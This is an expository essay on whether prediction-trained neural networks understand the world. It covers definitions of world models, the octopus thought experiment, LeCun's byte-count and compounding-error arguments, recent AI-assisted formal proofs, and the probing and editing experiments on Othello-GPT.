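# Do deep learning systems understand the world? Prediction, world models and objective-driven architectures

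## What is in dispute and the terms of the debate

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, learns a task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. The best-known systems learn by prediction. Developers hide part of a text or video, the network guesses the hidden part, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the guesses. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether a network trained this way comes to understand the world that the text or video depicts.

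The Chinese article *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (Jiang, 2026) contrasts two answers to the question of what happens when someone knocks a glass off a table. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes seven or eight hundred characters about gravitational potential energy, elastic deformation and stress waves. A child of five or six says that the glass broke. Both answers are acceptable, so neither reveals much about what produced it.

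A system could correctly reply that a falling glass will shatter by relying on words that tend to occur together, such as "glass", "fell" and "shattered". It could also infer the breakage from an internal representation of the scene, with the glass at a certain height above a floor of a certain hardness. If the floor has a thick rug on it, or the glass is really a steel tumbler, a crude word association still leads to shattering, but the representation does not.

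### Next-token prediction

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares this with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network so as to reduce

−log p(next token | tokens so far),

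a penalty that is near zero when the network gave the right token a probability near one, and that grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. After "The glass slid off the table and", a well-trained model gives high probability to "fell" or "shattered" and hardly any to "sang". To write a whole reply, the program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again; the word for this is *autoregressive*. Developers usually go on to train the model to follow instructions and to reason, so a chatbot of 2026 is no longer a next-token predictor and nothing else.

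The penalty depends only on the probabilities, however the network arrives at them, and contains no term for glasses or floors. The open question is whether a network can produce good probabilities, across enough text, without some internal account of the things the text is about.

Two more terms make that question precise. The *state* of a system is the set of facts about it at one moment that determine what can happen next. For the glass, these include its position, speed, material and whatever is underneath it. A sentence about the accident usually leaves most of them out. A *representation* is a pattern in the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that varies with some part of the state and that later steps of the computation can use.

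### Maps and simulators

The idea that a mind carries a model of the world goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943) defined a model as a physical system with the same "relation-structure" as the process it imitates. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it adds together oscillations of different frequencies, and their sum follows the water level at a given place. Craik proposed that thought works in a similar way. It translates outside events into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into a prediction or an act. An engineer can therefore reject a bad bridge without sending a train over it. Craik added that any working model will break down somewhere, because it differs from what it imitates.

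In his best-known passage, Craik described an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, which it can use to try out alternatives before committing to one. Including actions matters because a person reaching for the falling glass needs to predict what will happen if they intervene. The tide predictor runs forward in time but has no setting for such an intervention.

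People now use "world model" in two senses. In the weak sense, a world model represents the present state, as a map does. In the strong sense, it also represents how actions change that state, as a simulator does. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, remarks in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that AI has used world models since the 1950s. Engineers generally wrote those early models by hand. The dispute is over whether a world model forms inside a network that nobody designed to have one.

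For the weak sense there is a fairly exact definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from a world w, which reaches the network only through some observation α(w), such as a sentence or a camera image. The first part of the network, f₁, turns that observation into activations. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function g, which reads the activations, and a simple description φ of the world, such that

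g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

In the glass example, w is the scene, α(w) is a sentence about it, φ(w) might be whether the glass is still on the table, and g is a small classifier, or *probe*, that recovers this fact from the activations. The probe must be simple because an unrestricted one could do the computation itself, and its success would not show that the network had done it. Li and colleagues also call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function recovers the same facts from the raw input. This condition excludes more than one might expect, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough geography. Finding geography in a network may therefore reveal more about the text than about the network.

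This definition requires more than correct answers. A table listing the resulting board for every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe would predict perfectly, but Li and colleagues see no use in calling it a model of the game. They leave the effects of actions for later work.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and the most prominent advocate of world models, uses the term in the strong sense. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he describes a system that takes the state of the world at time t and an imagined action, and predicts the state at time t + 1. A program with such a model can search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal state. For example, it could compare the predicted outcomes of catching the glass and letting it fall.

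Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a scale from memorisation to simulation, proposed by the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, using the solar system as an example. A look-up table returns memorised answers. A map also shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, gives their relative positions tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. The claim that a language model "has a world model" could refer to anything from the map upwards, and evidence that it has a map should not be taken as evidence that it has a simulator.

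### Three questions

People arguing about language models tend to conflate three questions: whether the model represents the world, whether it uses that representation when conditions change, and whether doing so amounts to understanding.

A successful probe is weak initial evidence that a model represents something. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare it to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word, because nothing uses the information in the ripples. Researchers therefore also carry out *interventions*, in which they change the activations that seem to encode a fact (for example, that the glass has landed) and check whether the output changes to match.

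A network can pass that test on familiar material and still fail on anything *out of distribution*, meaning unlike its training data. The usual cause is a *heuristic*, a rule that gives right answers in familiar cases without representing why they are right. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and had learned to treat a ruler as a sign of malignancy, because malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had rulers beside them. Another network played the video game Breakout very well, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that language models are more likely to be very large "bags of heuristics" than models of the world.

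Millière and Buckner point out that psychologists routinely attribute human errors to lapses of memory or attention, without inferring that the underlying ability is missing. Some errors by a language model may deserve the same treatment, provided there is independent evidence of what caused them. A wrong answer about the rug does not, on its own, show whether the network has no representation of the floor or has one and did not use it this time.

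Whether all this would amount to understanding depends partly on what the word means. Many researchers reason that humans understand physical things through mental models, so a network with similar models would understand them too. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, reject that inference. They hold that a system could track every object and every change of state and still miss what a person grasps, though they do not claim that AI systems are incapable of understanding. Philosophers have no agreed definition of understanding, so two people could accept the same experimental results and still disagree, for instance because one of them thinks that understanding a glass requires having handled something like one.

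### Who holds what

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is among the best-known critics of language models. She and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system which learns only from the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They made the argument with a thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on an undersea cable. Their objection is about what such a system can learn in principle, so better predictions would not refute it.

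Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes a more empirical case. *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025) defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of entities. Marcus thinks language models have none. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen in chess cannot jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game with one of his readers. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to play illegally after as few as four moves. Those systems are now more than a year old, but Marcus also objects to how language models are designed. He wants an explicit structure, like the record of the board in a conventional chess program. Li and colleagues are less strict and accept anything a simple probe can read. A network could therefore meet their standard without meeting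 his, which explains some of the dispute over whether world models "emerge". Marcus did allow that one result looked solid, for a network that plays the board game Othello.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has narrower doubts. In 2025 she was willing to compare the geographic information in word statistics to a map, and a model's tracking of who does what in a story to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. But she knew of "not much evidence" that models contain detailed causal simulators. She also has doubts about the enthusiasts for world models, and worries in Jiang's article that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks.

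Others think that good enough prediction produces understanding. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on text used for training: "This text is actually a projection of the world." The argument is that what people write depends on how the world is, so a network that predicts their text accurately has to recover some of that structure in compressed, usable form. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, has argued in interviews that predicting the next word well requires understanding the words before it. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google, defended a similar view in a debate with LeCun in late 2025. As The Decoder reports, Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, where a simple rule applied at enormous scale produces complicated things. He pointed to models that solved Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data, and to internal circuits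 for arithmetic that nobody had programmed. Such results are hard to explain as retrieval of stored text. They are less informative about whether models understand physical objects such as glasses and floors, because a mathematical problem's whole state is given in writing.

LeCun's position is easy to overstate. When the moderator asked whether language models understand meaning, Brown answered yes and LeCun "sort of", according to the notes in Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*. He is harsher about their grasp of physical reality, telling an audience at Brown University in April 2026 that they are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July he called them useful but no route to real intelligence.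 By then he had left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds the alternative. LeCun still accepts prediction as a way of learning. In LeCun and Manyika he recalls working for at least ten years on video prediction, hoping a system would learn from it that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. He objects to predicting every word or pixel, and wants networks to predict a more abstract description and plan with it.

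Other proponents of learned world models do not share all of these views. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, founded World Labs in 2024 to develop what she calls spatial intelligence. Jiang notes that its system Marble generates three-dimensional scenes from text, which is still well short of planning. Quanta Magazine lists Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, with LeCun among those who consider world models essential, but Hassabis favours combining them with language models, and Google builds both. Sutskever and LeCun also agree that an intelligent system needs a world model, but they disagree about whether predicting text produces a good enough one. Experiments can provide direct evidence on that question.

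### What researchers believe

In May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies language software. They asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. The share was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association, so the 51% figure probably overstates how many researchers agreed at the time. For a model that also had access to other data, such as images or sensor readings, 67% agreed. The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, and very few respondents called the question ill-posed.

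In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025, this time including neuroscientists and cognitive scientists. Only 29% agreed that current systems were intelligent, and the number who called chatbots intelligent fell between the numbers for ants and amoebas. Given a list of abilities, only 36% ticked language understanding as one that current systems lack, which Højer and colleagues take as a sign of change since 2022. The comparison is shaky because the earlier survey asked about any model that could ever exist, while the later one asked people to tick what existing models lacked. Leaving a box unticked also may not mean that a respondent thought current systems had the ability, since 47% left embodiment unticked even though chatbots have no bodies.

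## Three arguments that predicting text is not enough

People who doubt that a text predictor can understand the world usually rely on one of three arguments. The first comes from linguistics and concerns meaning. LeCun has made the other two for years: that a small child takes in more data than a language model's entire training text contains, and that errors accumulate in a long output until it is almost certainly wrong. The three arguments are independent, and some have held up better than others.

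### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, start from definitions (NLU is natural language understanding). Marks on a page, bytes in a file and movements of the mouth are all *form*. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as

M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand e is to recover i. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window, and a listener works it out from what the words conventionally mean together with guesses about the speaker and the situation.

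Given these definitions, the argument is short:

1. Meaning relates expressions to things that are not language.
2. A model trained to predict strings of text receives expressions and nothing else.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to reveal what they relate to.
4. Therefore the model cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that expressions carry too little information, which the octopus thought experiment is meant to support. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

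The octopus handles small talk well, since a friendly reply only has to fit what came before. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks B how it went. The octopus remembers how B responded to messages about ropes and nails, and sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, when a bear chases A and she begs for help making a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

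The argument has two well-known precursors. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following rules in a library of books. From outside, this "Chinese room" appears to understand the language, but Searle held that nothing inside it does. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words. He called this the symbol grounding problem. His remedy, which *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?* outlines, is to learn a minimal set of words through the senses and define the rest of the vocabulary in terms of them. Searle assumed that the room's answers would be flawless, so no test of the answers could prove him wrong. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form will fail a sensitive enough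 test, so at least part of their case can be checked.

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. One suggestion it gave for dealing with the bear was to punch it with a stick and then run to the store. Asked to complete "Three plus five equals", it answered seven on one attempt and six on another. They judged the sum to be beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". That forecast soon failed, and *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) could already cite language models that solved complex quantitative problems.

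Sutskever has an explanation for such progress. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model can predict the next token well only if it understands "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". As it stands, this is only an assertion, and whether it is true depends on what counts as predicting "well", because a model could predict most text accurately and still fail on the rest.

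Piantadosi and Hill come closer to giving an argument. They describe text as a low-dimensional projection of the way people use concepts, and point out that one can sometimes recover a system from a projection of it. For example, an observer who sees only a pendulum's horizontal position can't tell from one reading which way it is swinging. Two readings a moment apart show the direction, and a list of positions therefore also gives the speed. In 1980 the physicist Norman Packard and colleagues showed that a single series of measurements can reveal the geometry of much less obvious systems.

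Bender and Koller also call text a projection, in their case of intents into forms, but they call reconstruction from the forms alone "hopeless". The two sides therefore use nearly the same words but disagree about whether a learner can undo the projection. The pendulum example partly supports each side. A learner can reconstruct the shape of the system from a series of readings, but the reconstruction has its own coordinates, and nothing in it identifies which direction is speed. Similarly, an octopus that succeeded in this way would know how coconuts relate to ropes, trees and hunger, but it still could not identify a coconut among other objects.

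Piantadosi and Hill argue that an unlabelled structure of that kind is already a good part of meaning. They defend a *conceptual role* theory, in which a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. "Justice" has no object to point at, and nobody has seen an "aphid-sized accordion", yet both expressions mean something. Postage stamps could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online, and people would still recognise them from their connection with payment, letters and delivery. Likewise, most people who use f = ma could say very little about what mass ultimately is.

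They also have some evidence that text contains relations one might expect only the senses to provide. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that a model trained on text had recovered key features of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours lie close to which. That same year, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found that language models needed only a few examples tied to real colours or directions to line up their structure with the real one. This comes close to Harnad's remedy, except that the structure comes first and the anchors afterwards. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. They compare it to people who do not know that water is H₂O but still mean something by "water".

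Another reply does not depend on what the octopus knows. People who have never perceived the Andromeda galaxy can still refer to it, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history. Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), argue that a model trained on that community's writing may inherit reference in much the same way, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. But *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even n-gram models, which only count short runs of words, produce meaningful text. If so, meaningful output is weak evidence that a system understands anything, which limits how much this reply helps. Philosophers also disagree about whether the output is meaningful at all, and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the opposite view in its title.

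Bender and Koller agree that a model that also trains on data from outside language, such as images and sound, could learn meaning to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. They also exempt training on tasks in which people have marked how texts relate to each other, for example whether one sentence follows from another. Their argument therefore does not cover most leading chatbots of 2026, which have also learned from pictures and human feedback.

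The argument may not apply to ordinary text either. In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no record of what any program does when it runs. They say the model could not work out a program's output. Colleagues objected that real code includes unit tests, short checks that state what output a function should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller reply that these tests provide partial grounding, and that a human developer would first have to equip the learner to recognise them.

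The second half of that reply seems wrong. A network that has to predict the text of a unit test must produce the correct output value, whether or not anyone has told it what a test is. Much other writing is similar, such as exam questions followed by answers, or accident reports that describe a situation and its outcome. Such text is still only form, but it records what happened in the world.

The argument about meaning shows that text alone will not let a system recognise a coconut by sight, but the system may still have a usable representation of how coconuts behave. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) warn against drawing any conclusion about understanding simply from the claim that a system "only predicts the next token", an error they call the Re-description Fallacy. Describing what a network outputs does not explain how it produces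 that output. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's internal workings, as they have done with a network that plays Othello.

### A child's bytes and a model's bytes

Citi Newsroom reported that LeCun told a conference in Paris that systems trained purely on text "don't have any understanding of the underlying reality". He argues roughly that children learn how objects behave mostly by observing them, that by the age of four they have taken in as many bytes as the largest text collections contain, and that most of what those bytes convey is never written down. On this argument, a model that learns only from text will lack the physical knowledge of a small child.

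He supports the premise about quantity with a sum. In the version that LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, presented in September of that year, a language model trains on 3 × 10¹³ tokens of about three bytes each, which makes 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have some 2 million fibres between them, each carrying about one byte per second, so the child's total is

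16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

LeCun rounds this to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ and concludes that the child has seen more. Eighteen months earlier, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) had estimated that the child had seen 50 times as much.

| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 1 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Text, total bytes | 0.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
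| Bytes per second in each nerve fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Child, total bytes | 11.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |
| Child divided by text | 58 | 1.3 |

Most of the drop comes from a tenfold cut in the assumed capacity of a nerve fibre. The rest comes from LeCun tripling the number of text tokens and raising the size of each from two bytes to three. Doubling the text once more would give the model more data than the child. LeCun's argument does not really depend on the child having more, though. At the event that IBM describes, he claimed only that the amounts are comparable, and a rough equality would still be striking if bytes measured what matters.

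They do so poorly. The nerve sends its two million bytes per second even when the child is staring at a wall, and in a busy room each moment still looks much like the one before. LeCun's own research programme assumes this. In the slides with the byte count, he also complains that video generators must predict every detail, "including irrelevant ones", and recommends networks that discard whatever is irrelevant or unpredictable. If most of the incoming signal should be discarded, its raw size is a bad guide to how much there is to learn from it. Redundancy is useful, because a learner that trains by predicting needs regularities to find and could learn nothing from pure noise. But this is a reason to count regularities, and nobody has done that for either side of the comparison.

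Text, meanwhile, is what people have already selected from experience. "Glasses break on stone floors" condenses a good many breakages into a few words.

People blind from birth are a more direct problem for LeCun's calculation. They learn that unsupported things fall and that a cup holds water without any of the visual data he counts. His answer, in IBM's account, is that for blind children "it's touch". That is plausible, but it abandons the calculation, which was based on optic nerve fibres. A child who explores by touch is also mostly pushing, squeezing and dropping things, so acting on objects may matter more than how much data the senses carry. Bender and Koller make a related point about language, citing Dutch children who chose to watch German television and did not learn German from it.

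LeCun has made a testable prediction from the premise that physical common sense never gets written down. In early 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning*, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Anyone can see that the object will move too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, and he said that a model trained on text, even one as powerful as "your GPT 5000", would never learn it.

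Language models could soon solve physics problems of about this difficulty. West (2023), in *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, gave two versions of ChatGPT the Force Concept Inventory, a standard test of whether students grasp Newton's mechanics. The version built on GPT-3.5 showed close to a minimal understanding, and the one built on GPT-4 scored much higher. LeCun was probably right that few authors state the fact about the table, but he seems to have underestimated how much a network can work out from related facts about friction, trays, lorries and passengers on buses.

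Putting his exact question to a model today would prove little, because transcripts of the interview, including the answer, are on the web. A better test would change the situation, for example by jerking the table away very fast or using a marble as the object. The object would then not simply travel along with the table, and a model that has only learned the stock reply would get this wrong. Tests with robots and unfamiliar images go further.

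A related but stronger argument concerns efficiency. LeCun estimates on his slide that a person would need 450,000 years to read the training text, though this treats every token as a word, and his own word count gives about 300,000. Children need far less language than that, and teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours. Even Sutskever, who is confident in prediction, said in Patel (2025), *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This suggests that something is missing from the way current networks learn, but not that the missing thing is video. LeCun's favourite comparison, that existing systems do not understand the world "as well as a housecat" (quoted in Currin (2024), *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*), has a similar limit. Cats prove that an animal can learn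 physics without text, but they don't show whether text could also teach it.

### Errors that multiply

LeCun's remaining argument is about length. Suppose that each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The text is still correct after one token with probability 1 − e, after two with probability (1 − e)², and after n tokens with probability

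P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

For e = 0.01 and n = 500, this gives 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066, or about one correct answer in 150. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the figure rises to 61% for 500 tokens but falls below 1% for 5,000. In his March 2024 slides, LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". By September 2025, he had added the condition "assuming independence of errors" to the formula.

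The condition matters a great deal because the preceding text nearly determines most tokens in most prose, and the risk of error is concentrated in the few that involve a real choice. If ten of the 500 tokens each have a 1% risk and the others almost none, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

The formula also assumes that no error is ever repaired by what follows, and models do sometimes write that the last step was wrong and redo it. Let r be the probability, at each token, that a text which has gone astray gets back on track. In a long text, the probability of being on track at any given point then settles at

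r / (e + r),

which for e = 0.01 and r = 0.1 is about 91%, at token 500 and at token 50,000 alike.

LeCun could reply that he has ruled out repair by definition. His diagram shows a tree of all possible token sequences with a subtree of correct ones, and a sequence that leaves the subtree cannot re-enter it. But then a mistake that the model can still correct has not left the subtree. The probability e is therefore tiny, because it covers only mistakes that no later text could correct, and there is no reason to expect one of those every hundred tokens. A large e would have to include mistakes that can often be corrected.

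Models' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that models were bad at multi-step reasoning without writing out the steps, but quite good when allowed to write them out. If every additional token only added a risk of error, writing out the steps would make them worse.

The formula should apply best to mathematical proof, where one false step can ruin the whole. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean community confirmed it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

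If each of those lines had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing an independent, unrepaired error, the probability of a flawless proof would be about 4 in 100 million. A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the first. At one error per thousand lines, it would have had no realistic chance of being flawless either.

AI systems have had more than one such success. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discussed them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a determinant grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. VP ≠ VNP means that no method for computing the permanent achieves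 this. Both proofs have Lean versions.

Part of this success comes from the proof checker, which lets the model correct errors piece by piece. For the earlier 500-token answer with e = 0.01, a model that could test only complete answers would need about 150 attempts on average, or some 76,000 tokens. If it could check its work after every 50 tokens and rewrite any piece that failed, each piece would be right with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 and take 1.65 attempts on average, so the whole answer would take about 830 tokens. With a reliable check on each piece, the expected number of tokens grows in proportion to the answer's length rather than exponentially. Lean suits this method because a long proof breaks up into lemmas that the computer can check one by one.

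However, a checker can reject a bad lemma but cannot suggest a good one, so the ideas had to come from Claude and Alpöge. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). People also have to confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, since Lean would also certify a valid proof of a different statement. The result came from a language model, a mathematician and a checker working together. If that combination counts as a major redesign, the claim on LeCun's slide still holds, but the component that writes the proof still produces one token after another.

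His broader claims from the same period have fared worse. The March 2024 slides list "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things autoregressive models are not good for. Two months later he told the *Financial Times* that such models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term", according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence*. But in Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he proposes that intelligence means solving "new problems you've not been trained to solve", and by that standard a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had eluded mathematicians since 1859, must count. The proof came 32 months after the slides, which include an illustrative prompt asking Meta's image generator for a Harvard mathematician proving the hypothesis "with the help of an intelligent robot".

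These results do not carry over directly to physical problems. No equivalent of Lean can certify in advance that a wardrobe will go round the bend in a staircase. Someone has to try it or predict the outcome with a world model. If the world model predicts step by step, its errors can accumulate just as a language model's can.

That includes the planner LeCun proposes. LeCun's slides show one world model applied over and over, with each predicted state going back in to produce the next. The predictions are in latent space, the space of a network's internal vectors, as opposed to words or pixels. If each step has a probability e of going badly enough to spoil the plan, a plan of n steps survives with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, under the same assumptions as before. Errors in latent space can also grow gradually. If every step adds an error of size δ and multiplies the existing error by L, the total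 after n steps is

δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

For L = 1.1 and 50 steps, this is more than a thousand times δ, but for L = 0.9 it never exceeds ten times δ, however long the plan. Abstract predictions might keep L or n small, but predicting vectors instead of words does not guarantee this.

Control engineers have had a remedy for accumulated error since the 1960s, which LeCun explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast. They carry out only the first action of a plan, observe the result, and plan again from there. The new observation removes much of the error, just as rejecting a lemma stops a proof from building on a mistake. A language model gets the same kind of correction when it runs code it wrote and reads the error message.

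## The board state inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre. A player moves by placing a disc so that one or more enemy discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between it and another of the player's discs. The player then flips those enemy discs to their own colour. A move that flips no discs is illegal.

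Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used Othello to study what a next-token predictor learns about the process behind its data. Othello is simpler than chess but has far too many possible games for a network to memorise. The record of a game lists only the squares played, in order. It omits the colours of the discs, which can change many times and which legal moves depend on. If Black opens at C5, for example, the white disc on D5 turns black, and White may reply at C4, C6 or E6. Someone who forgot to turn that disc over would wrongly allow B5, D3 and F5 and rule out C6.

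### Training on move names alone

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer passes a sequence through a stack of layers, and in each layer the activations for one token can draw on those for earlier tokens. Othello-GPT has eight layers, each of which outputs 512 activations per move, and about 25 million adjustable numbers. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was the names of 60 squares, since nobody plays on the four central ones. Nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board at all. Because the moves were random, strategy didn't help predict them, and the best possible prediction gave every legal move the same probability.

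In games it had not seen, the network's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. For another copy, trained on championship games, the rate was 5.17%. That copy had only about 110,000 training games, which may account for much of the difference.

To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree. On sequences absent from its training data, the network still erred only 0.02% of the time. Different orders of play can lead to the same position, so some of the boards in the test may not have been new. But the network receives only moves, so it could not have achieved this result by recalling stored games.

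### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to recover the board from the activations. For each square, a linear probe computes three weighted sums of the 512 activations, one each for black, white and empty, and picks the highest. These probes did badly, with error rates above 20% at every layer. They did little better than probes on an untrained network, which erred about 27% of the time. (Always answering "empty" gives 47%.)

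A two-layer probe did far better. It computes

W₁ ReLU(W₂x),

where x is the list of activations, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its error fell to 1.7% after the seventh layer. On the untrained network the same kind of probe still erred about 25% of the time, so it could not simply work out the board from whatever trace of the moves a random network preserves. It might still have finished a calculation that the trained network had only begun. Nor does a successful probe show that the network uses what the probe finds, which was the point of Millière and Buckner's comparison with ripples in a pond.

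For this reason, Li and colleagues also edited the activations. They took a position B and chose a board B′ that differed from it in one square, for example with a white disc turned black. They then adjusted the activations in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂ℒ(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where p(x) is the probe's reading of the board, ℒ measures how far that reading is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. The network's weights stayed as they were. Later layers also draw on activations from before the edit and can undo it, so the best results came from repeating the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

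Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves in B′ with the network's N most probable moves. They counted both the illegal moves on the network's list and the legal moves missing from it, so each wrong move counted as two errors. Judged against B′, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, or about one wrong move in 17 positions. In a second set of 1,000 cases, the edited boards were ones that no legal game can reach, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. No training game had reached such a position, so the network could not have been recalling which moves usually follow it.

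Editing one square at a time also showed which squares mattered for a given move. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because of how the researchers labelled the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. These probes were right up to 99.6% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reported 99.4% accuracy for the same kind of probe on 1,000 new games.

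The reason is simple arithmetic. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is then

m × s.

A linear probe can add weighted inputs but cannot multiply them. It could find the empty squares but do little more than guess the discs' colours. Discs cover about 47% of the squares, so guessing would give an error rate of roughly 23%, close to that of the linear probes of 2022. A two-layer probe can approximate the product.

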